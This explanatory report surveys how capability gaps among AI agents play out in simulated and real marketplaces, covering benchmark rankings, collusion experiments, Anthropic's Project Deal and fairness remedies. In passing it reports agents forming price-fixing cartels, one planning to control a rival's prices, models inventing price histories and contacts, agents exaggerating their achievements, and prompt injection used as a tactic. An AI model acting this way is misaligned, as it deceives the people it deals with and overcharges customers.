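A seller with more cash can buy more stock, so money can create feedback. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. In the Arena version of this test, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares models from three families. The table shows average final balances over six solo runs per model and four shared games.

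| Model | Alone | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Sol finished 37% ahead of Grok and 56% ahead of Opus when each ran alone, but only 33% and 30% ahead when they competed. If Sol's early success had held its rivals back, its lead should have been larger in competition, so skill seems to explain most of the ranking. The comparison can't rule out that profits also compounded within each business.

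Sol won three of the four shared games, which is weak evidence by itself. If three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three of four games a third of the time.

A rich agent could also use its money to control a poorer one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This would be the same kind of feedback as in the example, but a plan in one run does not show that the strategy works.

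### Memory, reputation and choice of partners

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, lets agents from several model families work together for months. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and all share a group chat. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) describes 19 models that pursued 16 goals between April and December 2025. Claude agents led on nearly every goal. In a contest to sell merchandise, for example, Claude Opus 4 made a profit of $126, while its competitors made about $40.

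This is one of the longest-lasting rankings observed among language models, but its cause is unclear. The Village ran only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, so the effects of skill and history can't be separated. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly clicked in the wrong place and recorded the failures as faults in the system. It then expected more faults, and spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. Its notes may have prolonged a problem that a fresh copy would have solved.

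The way agents store memories makes such errors hard to undo. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that Village agents regularly summarise their memory files. The summaries often keep a conclusion but omit the doubts and reasoning behind it.

An agent's reputation can similarly persist after evidence contradicts it. In one Village game, agents tried to identify saboteurs and vote them out. They removed an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". They also removed GPT-5 after a DeepSeek agent mistook its untidy code for a secret message.

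Agents can therefore lose partners because of a mistaken reputation. But the game gave them a reason to be suspicious, so they probably excluded one another more readily than they would in ordinary work. There is less evidence for the reverse effect, in which success brings a strong model more or better partners, and so more success. Testing for it would require letting agents choose their partners freely over many rounds.

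Other kinds of interaction reduce a leader's advantage. When Village agents competed to win as many computer games as possible, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. In repeat experiments without shared messages, agents stayed with the first game they tried. A lead based on a good discovery may not last if rivals can copy it.

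### Focal points and coalitions

With three or more agents, some can join forces against others. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that capable models could keep their advantage when more than two parties took part, and that the advantage sometimes grew. They attribute the effect to focal points and coalitions. This finding does not show that the advantage lasts over many rounds.

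A focal point is an option that stands out, so people expect one another to choose it. If ten agents must divide ten items, they can't easily compare every possible division. The first clear, complete proposal may become the one they all discuss, and a strong agent that makes it can propose a generous share for itself. Opening offers have a similar effect in two-party bargaining.

Coalitions can help a strong agent stay ahead, but they can also end its lead. Suppose three agents divide $90 per round by majority vote. An even split gives each $30, but any two can take $45 each and leave the third with nothing. If the strong agent is always in the winning pair and the other two take turns as its partner, it collects $450 over ten rounds and they collect $225 each. If the two weaker agents ally permanently instead, the strong one gets nothing.

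Language models have formed coalitions in several experiments. In the multi-party negotiations in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), an adversarial agent could organise others against a chosen target. The researchers had steered agents toward greed or manipulation, so this result does not depend on a capability gap. In the tests by Andon Labs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Such a cartel takes money from customers, but it may not change the ranking of its members.

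### Roles that no one assigned

Repeated interaction can also give each agent a recognisable role. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) tested whether such roles appear when the prompt assigns none. Seven open-weight models, including Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and Kimi, planned a food delivery app or a festival in a group chat. Each agent's prompt gave only its own name and the others' names. The study covered 208 runs under 12 sets of conditions.

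Two other models labelled all 13,786 messages for five kinds of behaviour, such as leading, agreeing and discussing technical design. El Kandoussi compared the agents' behaviour profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 when they share none.

| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Seven models with neutral names | 0.56 |
| Seven models with their real names | 0.77 |
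| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Seven models with an empty prompt | 0.89 |

Mixed groups had much more varied profiles than groups of copies of one model. The difference shrank when agents saw names such as "GPT-OSS 120B", which reveal both family and size. All the models shifted toward technical discussion. The others did not defer to the largest model, and no model became dominant. By contrast, telling models that their partner was their manager made them easier to persuade.

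El Kandoussi argues that the roles come from interaction, because 64.3% of messages in the mixed groups showed at least one of the five behaviours, compared with 4.2% when the models worked alone. This is not conclusive, because a model working alone has no one to lead or agree with, so most of these behaviours would disappear even if each model had a fixed style of conversation. A stronger test would be to move one model between several groups and check whether its role changed.

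The groups did sometimes adapt to the absence of an eighth member, a retired DeepSeek model that returned only error messages. In 6 of 21 ordinary runs, other agents responded, usually by commenting on the absence and occasionally by taking over or reassigning the model's work.

A capability hierarchy ranks models by outcomes, such as profits or correct answers, so stable roles alone do not establish one. The study did not measure how good the plans were. A model that always leads the discussion could contribute less than one that checks the budget.

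The AI Village gives a clearer example of influence without success. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced every other agent that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours as a result. Tekofsky also describes lasting habits in each model family. OpenAI agents often left their goals to work on spreadsheets, Gemini agents assumed that systems were broken, and Claude agents exaggerated their achievements. These habits make behaviour predictable and may affect results, but they do not by themselves produce a ranking of the models.

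### Price leaders and followers

Sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 per round at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns 14 in that round, and its rival then charges the competitive price forever.

Let *δ* be the seller's discount factor, the same measure of patience as in bargaining. Keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth 14 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The seller therefore has no reason to undercut if

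*δ* ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.5

Both sellers must be this patient, so one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion. Missing data can also end it, because a rival can't punish a price cut that it does not notice. If it notices with probability *ρ*, the condition becomes

*δ* ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 10 + *ρ*(10 − 6))

When *ρ* is one half, the required patience rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. The better-informed seller is the one tempted to cut prices, because its cuts are more likely to go unnoticed.

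In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to plan experiments with language models. Their agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds without knowing the formula for demand. Most agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The researchers set each agent's patience in its prompt and ran every pairing ten times.

| Pair | Price above the competitive level | Rounds until prices settled |
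|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 195 |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | 7% | 151 |
| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters, both patient | 21% | 458 |

An earlier summary, *AI Pricing, Agent Heterogeneity, and Collusion*, says that differences in "sophistication" and data access weaken collusion. In the experiments, the difference in "sophistication" was one of patience rather than capability. The gap in model size slowed collusion but hardly reduced it. Both sizes came from the same model family, so a difference in family does not explain the result.

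The experiments don't fully show that differences between sellers weaken collusion by themselves. The price for the pair with unequal patience ended almost exactly midway between the prices for the two matched pairs, so having only one patient seller instead of two could explain the lower price. With GPT-5-mini, the unequal pair's price was 36% above the competitive level, well above the midpoint of 14%. The data test also didn't include a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices.

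In a typical run with models of unequal size, the larger model became the price leader. It held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. The larger model then settled on a price slightly below the smaller one's. The table shows what each seller would earn, calculated by applying the experiment's demand formula to the prices in typical runs.

| Pair | Prices | Profit per round |
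|---|---|---|
| Two equal, patient sellers | $1.80 and $1.80 | 0.327 each |
| Larger and smaller model | $1.75 and $1.80 | 0.343 and 0.300 |
| With and without rival's price data | $1.55 and $1.60 | 0.277 and 0.248 |
| Two competitive sellers | $1.47 and $1.47 | 0.222 each |

As leader, the larger model earned more than the follower, but the follower still earned more than it would have under competition. Neither had much incentive to change the arrangement, so the ranking could last without any feedback. The seller with better data also earned more than its rival, but less than either of two equally informed sellers.

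### What overturns a ranking

**New models.** In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in the solo vending test and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. By September, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515. An upgrade can also move a model family down the ranking, as when Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, which had averaged $11,182.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier versions, both alone and in competition, and joined price cartels less often. Its better behaviour may have reduced its profit. But Opus 5.5 invented price histories to mislead suppliers and still finished behind Opus 5, so deception does not guarantee a high rank.

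Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised the test, suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A generally strong model may therefore perform poorly if it misjudges the situation.

**New tools and scaffolds.** DeepSeek-V3.2 won the AI Village's chess tournament by using Stockfish, a chess program, so its win is weak evidence of its own chess ability. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* warns that scaffold design can strongly affect scores in group tests. A model that struggles to use a mouse may rise in the ranking when its owner lets it type commands instead.

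Although Claude agents led on most Village goals, o3 won the debate contest. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) put eleven models into 30 games in which they fought until one was left. The inexpensive Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the games, compared with 9% expected if the models were equal, and three models never won. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling others where it was, which is a poor strategy in a fight but could be useful in a shared task.

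Some groups fall apart before a lasting order forms. Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve* describes five simulated societies that Emergence AI created in May 2026, with agents running on models from several developers. Social order broke down in four of the five, and every agent died in one.

The length of a contest can also decide who wins. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses and compete on profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, and all fifteen lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, after spending only $65 per business on advertising. Spending little was enough to win over 77 hours, but over a year, a model that spent more at the start to find customers might overtake Astra.

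## Unequal agents acting for people: evidence, fairness and remedies

Most bargaining experiments use invented goods, so no person gains or loses anything, but in two projects at Anthropic, agents traded employees' real belongings. In Project Deal, people with a weaker agent got worse prices, and there is little sign that they noticed. Whether that was unfair depends on the standard of fairness used, and some obvious remedies can make everyone worse off.

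Companies already offer agents to both sides of a sale. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* mentions OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, which can complete purchases for customers, and Shopify Sidekick and Meta's Business AI, which help merchants. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) describes two newer consumer agents, Muse and Instinct, which can search for and compare offers and should eventually be able to buy.

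### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and could not consult the people they represented.

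Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants did not know about the comparison. They exchanged goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals, about five per person, worth just over $4,000 in total.

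People were randomly assigned a model, so differences between them don't explain the results. A difference in model family doesn't explain them either, because both models are Claude. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
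|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects were about a fifth of the median price of $12, but some individual differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. This fits the evidence that opening offers largely determine who gets more.

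By these estimates, each person gains by upgrading from Haiku to Opus, whatever the other side does. But if both upgrade, the two price effects nearly cancel, and the agreed price would be only $0.23 higher.

There is no sign in the totals that the extra deals made the market as a whole better off. The four markets produced 782 deals together. The real one had 186, and the other three averaged about 199. Replacing half of the Opus agents with Haiku does not seem to have reduced the number of deals. Opus users may therefore have made many of their extra deals at the expense of Haiku users, who would otherwise have bought or sold the same things.

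These results come from one company, where volunteers traded cheap goods with colleagues. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Strangers or companies might bargain harder, which could widen the gap.

### What the participants noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant balanced and either end meant unfairly favouring one side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average about 4, but satisfaction hardly differed either.

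Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. This is weaker evidence that people could not tell the difference, because a moderate preference could easily have gone undetected in a sample this small. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant.

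The disadvantage is hard to notice because someone who sells a lamp for $10 doesn't learn that another agent would have got $13. People care about what they get as well as the price. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake that probably matters more to most people than paying $2.45 too much. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

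### Project Swap

Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, Project Swap, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

To measure how well the agents understood people's tastes, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared this ranking with the agent's. On average, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent choosing between two of these books would still pick the one the participant liked less about two times in five.

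The markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals. Bad trading contributed much less. A strong agent that misunderstands what its principal wants will bargain well for the wrong book, so some people might benefit more from a longer interview than from a better model.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The reruns allow a better comparison than Project Deal's four markets because the researchers could change one thing at a time and average out much of the luck in any single run.

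### Models, instructions and the MIT competition

In Project Deal, too, instructions seemed to matter little. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than others, which could also be due to chance.

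The estimate for buyers is too imprecise to show that instructions matter less than the model. Its p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval from paying roughly $3.30 less to paying roughly $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers more than the $2.45 they saved by having Opus. Anthropic mentions a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. Project Swap is better evidence that the model matters more than the instructions.

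In an international negotiation competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated against one another in a round-robin tournament. According to MIT Sloan, warmer agents got better outcomes, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end without one.

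Both results can be true. The competition compared prompts with each other, so it shows that some instructions work better than others, but not how much a stronger model would add. The two groups also wrote different kinds of instructions. Competitors designed whole strategies, including step-by-step reasoning and prompt injection, which is text written to make the other agent do something the person it represents does not want. Anthropic's employees mostly made brief requests about style, such as one employee's request that his agent talk like an exasperated cowboy.

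Aggressive agents fail to agree more often than warm ones, so they can look better when only completed deals are compared and worse when failed negotiations count as zero.

A user with a weak model should therefore still write good instructions, but can't count on them to close the gap, because the other person can write good instructions too.

### Five standards of fairness

Suppose the owner of the broken bike would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. The surplus is $50, and **equal division** requires a price of $55. The seller gets only $8 of the surplus at Haiku's price of $38, and $35 at a price of $65. By this standard, the first price is unfair to the seller and the second is unfair to the buyer, even though two equally strong agents agreed on the $65 deal.

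The **Nash division** is also $55 here, but it can differ from an equal division when people swap things without money. Suppose Ann and Ben can make one of three book swaps, and each scores the swaps for enjoyment on their own scale.

| Swap | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |

Equal division favours swap A, the Nash division favours B, and a market designer who wants the largest total would choose C. If Ann doubled all her scores, every product would double and the Nash choice would still be B, but her gain from swap A would no longer equal Ben's. The Nash division is therefore easier to defend when no one can compare people's enjoyment on a common scale.

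Another standard is that **no one should be worse off than without the stronger agent**. In Project Deal, a buyer whose seller upgraded from Haiku to Opus paid about $2.68 more, so the upgrade failed this standard unless it also led to a deal the buyer would otherwise have missed. The result may differ if "without" means having no agents at all, because someone who hates haggling may do better with a weak agent against a strong one than by bargaining in person.

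**Equal quality of representation** means that everyone's agent is equally good, regardless of the price the agents agree on. The all-Opus markets partly met this standard because everyone had the same model. But an agent also needs good information about the person it represents, and people differ in how much they say in an interview. Even identical agents can produce lopsided deals. When OpenAI's o3 sold to a copy of itself in the Yale tournament, the seller took about two thirds of the surplus.

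**Informed consent** requires people to know how good their agent is and to have a real choice about using it. Participants in Project Deal agreed to let Claude represent them, but they did not know that some would get a weaker version. This did not harm them because the real market used only Opus, but it could have in an ordinary market. A person who cannot afford a better agent also has little choice, even when fully informed.

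For everyday purchases, an equal split of the gains from trade is probably too demanding a standard. It depends on reservation prices, which each side has reason to hide, and few people expect a shop to split its profit with them. It seems more practical to ask that stronger agents leave others no worse off on average and that people know which model represents them. A marketplace operator could test the average effect by rerunning trades with different models, as Anthropic did.

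### The comparison with lawyers

One objection is that most societies already accept unequal lawyers in ordinary disputes, even though richer clients can afford better ones, who often get better results. Cheap agents might even reduce inequality. At Haiku 5.5's current prices, a negotiation in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs less than one cent, so people who would never hire a human negotiator could use an agent.

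Clients often can't judge a lawyer's work, which weakens the common reply that they can see the inequality between lawyers while users of weak agents can't see the inequality between agents. Anthropic also kept the models secret, so Project Deal does not show what people would have noticed or done if they had known. The reply supports telling people about their agents more than it supports banning unequal ones.

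Repeated losses are a better reason for concern. Most people rarely hire a lawyer, but an agent could handle most of a household's purchases. A loss of $2.45 on each of 200 purchases a year comes to $490. A weak model may also repeat the same mistakes for all its users, so sellers could learn to exploit millions of buyers at once. The losses could compound where early gains improve later bargaining positions.

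The comparison with lawyers also supports protecting the weaker party by setting a minimum standard for agents. Many countries provide a lawyer for criminal defendants who can't afford one, and professional rules require basic competence from every lawyer.

A good model may be affordable even for small purchases. The same negotiation would cost about 60 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, so upgrading would gain the user more than it costs if the gap between tiers is still worth around $2.45 per purchase. People might still use weak agents because an app chose the model for them or because they don't know that it matters. If everyone upgraded, they would all pay developers more and still negotiate roughly the same prices, unless the stronger agents also found new sources of value.

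### Better scaffolds for weak models

When a weak model negotiates, a program could look up recent prices for similar goods, set the opening offer, calculate each proposal's value and block any deal beyond the principal's limit, leaving the model to write the messages. *PieArena* suggests that such support can help, since weaker models gained more from a scaffold than leading ones did.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that a program of this kind could catch. In 8.9% of negotiations where Claude Sonnet 5 knew only its own valuation, it tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. A program could not calculate both shares without knowing the other side's values, but it could warn its principal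 how much worse the new offer was.

Principals with strong agents can use scaffolds too, so scaffolds narrow the gap only if they help weak models more than strong ones. They also can't supply information that the principal never gave the agent.

### Disclosure of the model used

One remedy is to tell people which model would represent them before they agree to use it. Project Deal suggests that the model's name alone would not be enough, because people could see their deals and still not recognise their disadvantage. A more useful notice would give the agent's record, such as the average price it gets for standard goods compared with other agents. A marketplace's operator often has the data to calculate this.

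Telling the other side which model an agent uses is riskier, because a seller's agent that knows the buyer's agent is weak could start at a higher price and concede less. Even when models are equally strong, a model's name can change how others treat it. In a purchasing task described earlier, Claude was much more generous to an agent labelled as another Claude. It therefore seems better to disclose the model to the person it represents and withhold it from the other agents. Neither Anthropic project tested this arrangement, so its effect on prices is unknown.

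### Revealing what each side values

Another possible remedy is to tell every agent how much the others value the goods, so that a strong agent gains less from guessing well. Erdogan and colleagues tested such disclosure with ten models in three kinds of market. Their clearest warning comes from double auctions, in which buyers and sellers name prices at the same time.

Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, each trying to trade one unit of the same good. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price. No one could revise an offer.

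For example, suppose the buyers value the good at 100, 80 and 60, and the sellers' costs are 40, 50 and 55. If all six report these figures truthfully, all three pairs trade, for total gains of 60 + 30 + 5 = 95. Suppose instead that every buyer bids 20 less than its value and every seller asks for 20 more than its cost. The bids are then 80, 60 and 40, and the asking prices are 60, 70 and 75. Only the first pair trades, so the total gains fall to 60. That pair's price is still 70 because the tougher demands cancel out, so no one gains from them.

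The researchers compared coarse information, where agents knew the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, with full information, where they knew the exact numbers. For groups in which all six agents ran on the same model, the table shows the gains from completed trades as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
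| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With full information, all ten models asked for prices further above their costs when selling, and nine bid further below their values when buying. The prices usually still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the pairs could not agree. Opus lost far more than the smaller Sonnet, so using a stronger model does not guarantee avoiding this problem. The harm was greatest when even the last profitable pair had a lot to gain.

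Full information also reduced gains in auctions that paired different models, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points across all six pairings of Grok 4.3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. These results cover the whole market, so they do not show whether disclosure narrowed the gap between a stronger and a weaker member.

When two agents exchanged goods by discussion, full information lowered the gains of two copies of GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised those of two copies of GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. Sol already found good trades from a simple ranking of the other side's preferences, and knowing the exact values mostly helped it claim more for itself. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to claim more, that agent gained 11.1 points and its partner lost 22.5. Luna had more to learn from the exact values about which trades were worthwhile.

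Exact values became more useful as the number of goods grew. With ten kinds of goods, full information improved results for nine of the ten models and left Sol's nearly unchanged. Having more kinds of goods allows many more possible exchanges, so a ranking is less likely to reveal the best one.

In bargaining over a single price, Erdogan and colleagues measured how evenly a deal divided the gains. If *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price, the score is

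4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

An equal split of the surplus scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, and no deal scores 0. In negotiations of up to six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. The Grok agents always reached agreement, but whichever agent went first took most of the surplus. Grok sellers got 98.7% of it when they went first and 17.4% when they went second.

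Knowing more doesn't necessarily protect the weaker party, either. When only the agent that moved second had exact information, it could still end up with less than its uninformed counterpart. A marketplace might help weak agents more by revealing that a profitable deal exists, or which goods each side prefers, than by revealing exact limits.

### Mediators

Exact values may be more useful to a neutral party than to the bargainers. Erdogan and colleagues asked a mediator to maximise the total gain from deals that both agents had to accept. With full information, the results were close to the best possible, whereas agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with coarse information.

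The division with the largest total gain is not always fair. In the book example, a mediator that maximised the total would propose swap C, and Ben would have some reason to accept because he would still gain a little. A mediator that maximised the Nash product would propose B. The experiment also supplied the mediator with true values, whereas real agents could mislead it to get a better deal. A strong agent might be better at misleading the mediator, so it could keep some of its advantage.

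A single agent could also represent everyone, which would remove the capability gap. Paliskara and colleagues found that, in all four of their simulated environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when all users shared one. Separate agents sometimes stalled, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. However, friends who order food together mostly want the same thing, whereas a buyer and seller disagree about price, and each would need to trust that the shared agent was not favouring the other.

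### Fixed protocols

Rules can directly reduce the advantage of bargaining skill. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a buyer values a bike at $80 and the highest rival bid is $60. The buyer pays $60 whether they bid $80 or $70. Bidding less than $80 can never lower the price, but it can lose the auction to a rival who bids, say, $75. Bidding more than $80 can only add wins in which the buyer pays more than the bike is worth to them. A weak agent that bids its principal's true value therefore does as well as any strategist. It still needs to know that value, which was the main difficulty in Project Swap.

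Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can make one buyer and one seller reveal their true values and also complete every worthwhile trade. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each side privately names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer then has a reason to name a price below their value, and the seller has a reason to name one above their cost. In the standard solution, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's cost. They obtain 84% of the possible gains on average, which is the most that any voluntary scheme without a subsidy can achieve in this case.

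A fixed price of $50, which each side can only accept or refuse, would obtain 75% of the possible gains. That sacrifices about nine percentage points but removes a strong agent's haggling advantage. The trade-off may be worthwhile for standard goods with a well-known price. A fixed price would have worked badly in Project Deal, where no one knew in advance how much anyone would value a broken bike or a lab-grown ruby.

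A protocol can also restrict what agents say. If they can send only prices and quantities, prompt injection becomes much harder and persuasion matters less. In the supply game described earlier, this restriction made the division between two copies of GPT-5-mini nearly even. But it also prevents agents from discussing a delivery date or an extra service that would make both sides better off.

In the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) traces the same trade-off through the history of trading rules, from floor traders to AI agents. Aldridge asks whether markets can be efficient and fair without participants revealing everything they know and want. The survey's conclusion is that new technology changes where the drawbacks implied by the impossibility results fall, but that the results still hold. Aldridge also calls allocation, the rules for who gets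 what, the missing layer in today's protocols for commerce between agents.

### Auctions with equal endowments

A rich principal can afford both a stronger agent and more of whatever the agents compete for. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency. Their agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power and access to private datasets. The proposal builds on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal purchasing power bidding for all the available resources. He considered the result fair if no one preferred another person's bundle to their own.

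Agents given equal currency may still differ in how well they spend it. Suppose two users each have 100 tokens, and the highest bidder for each resource pays its own bid. One user's agent correctly expects little competition for an hour of computing time and wins it with a bid of 31. The other user's agent, in the same situation, bids 90. Both users get an hour, but one has 69 tokens left for the next auction and the other has 10.

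Equal endowments would therefore work better with simple bidding rules, or with a program that turns each user's stated priorities into bids. They also suit ordinary shopping less well than a closed system, such as a company or university that shares out computing time, because a marketplace can give its users equal tokens for its own resources, but people selling goods such as bikes will still want real money.

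### Law and redress

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract with each other even if no person reviews the terms. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can use as a basis for their own laws. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong as a description of contract law.

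These laws mainly address whether a contract is valid and who is responsible for what the software does. They do not require an agent to bargain well. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, but buyers do not learn from this how their agent compares with the seller's. A person whose agent pays $15 for a $12 item therefore probably has a valid contract and no obvious complaint, as long as no one lied.

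In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with no one able to settle disputes between platforms, and argues for dividing powers among different institutions, as financial markets do.

Losses like those in Project Deal are especially hard to remedy because they are spread across many deals at slightly worse prices. No single deal looks unfair, and the people who lose may never complain, so someone with access to many transactions would have to look for the pattern. A regulator could require large marketplaces to assign different models at random in a small sample of trades, with the participants' consent, and to publish the difference in prices.

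## Evaluating a model whose results depend on its partners

Anyone evaluating a model that works with others has to choose which models to test it with. A marketplace that published the price difference between models, for example, would have to choose each model's opponents. The easiest test to run is self-play, in which a model interacts with copies of itself. Cross-play, in which it interacts with different models, often gives a different score and sometimes a different ranking.

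### Why a self-play score can mislead

Copies of an agent can succeed by sharing a convention that no one else knows. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partners' cards but not their own, and they can give only a few limited hints. One agent might use any hint about colour to mean "play your newest card". A copy will understand this, but a different agent may play the wrong card. The score in self-play, where the agent is paired with copies of itself, is high even though the convention is arbitrary.

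*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such agents' scores fall with unfamiliar partners. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, where the maximum is 25. The human-trained bots learned from records of people's games, and the Will-Hanabi bot is a program that follows conventions human players use.

| Agent | With a copy | With a separately made version | With human-trained bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
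|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
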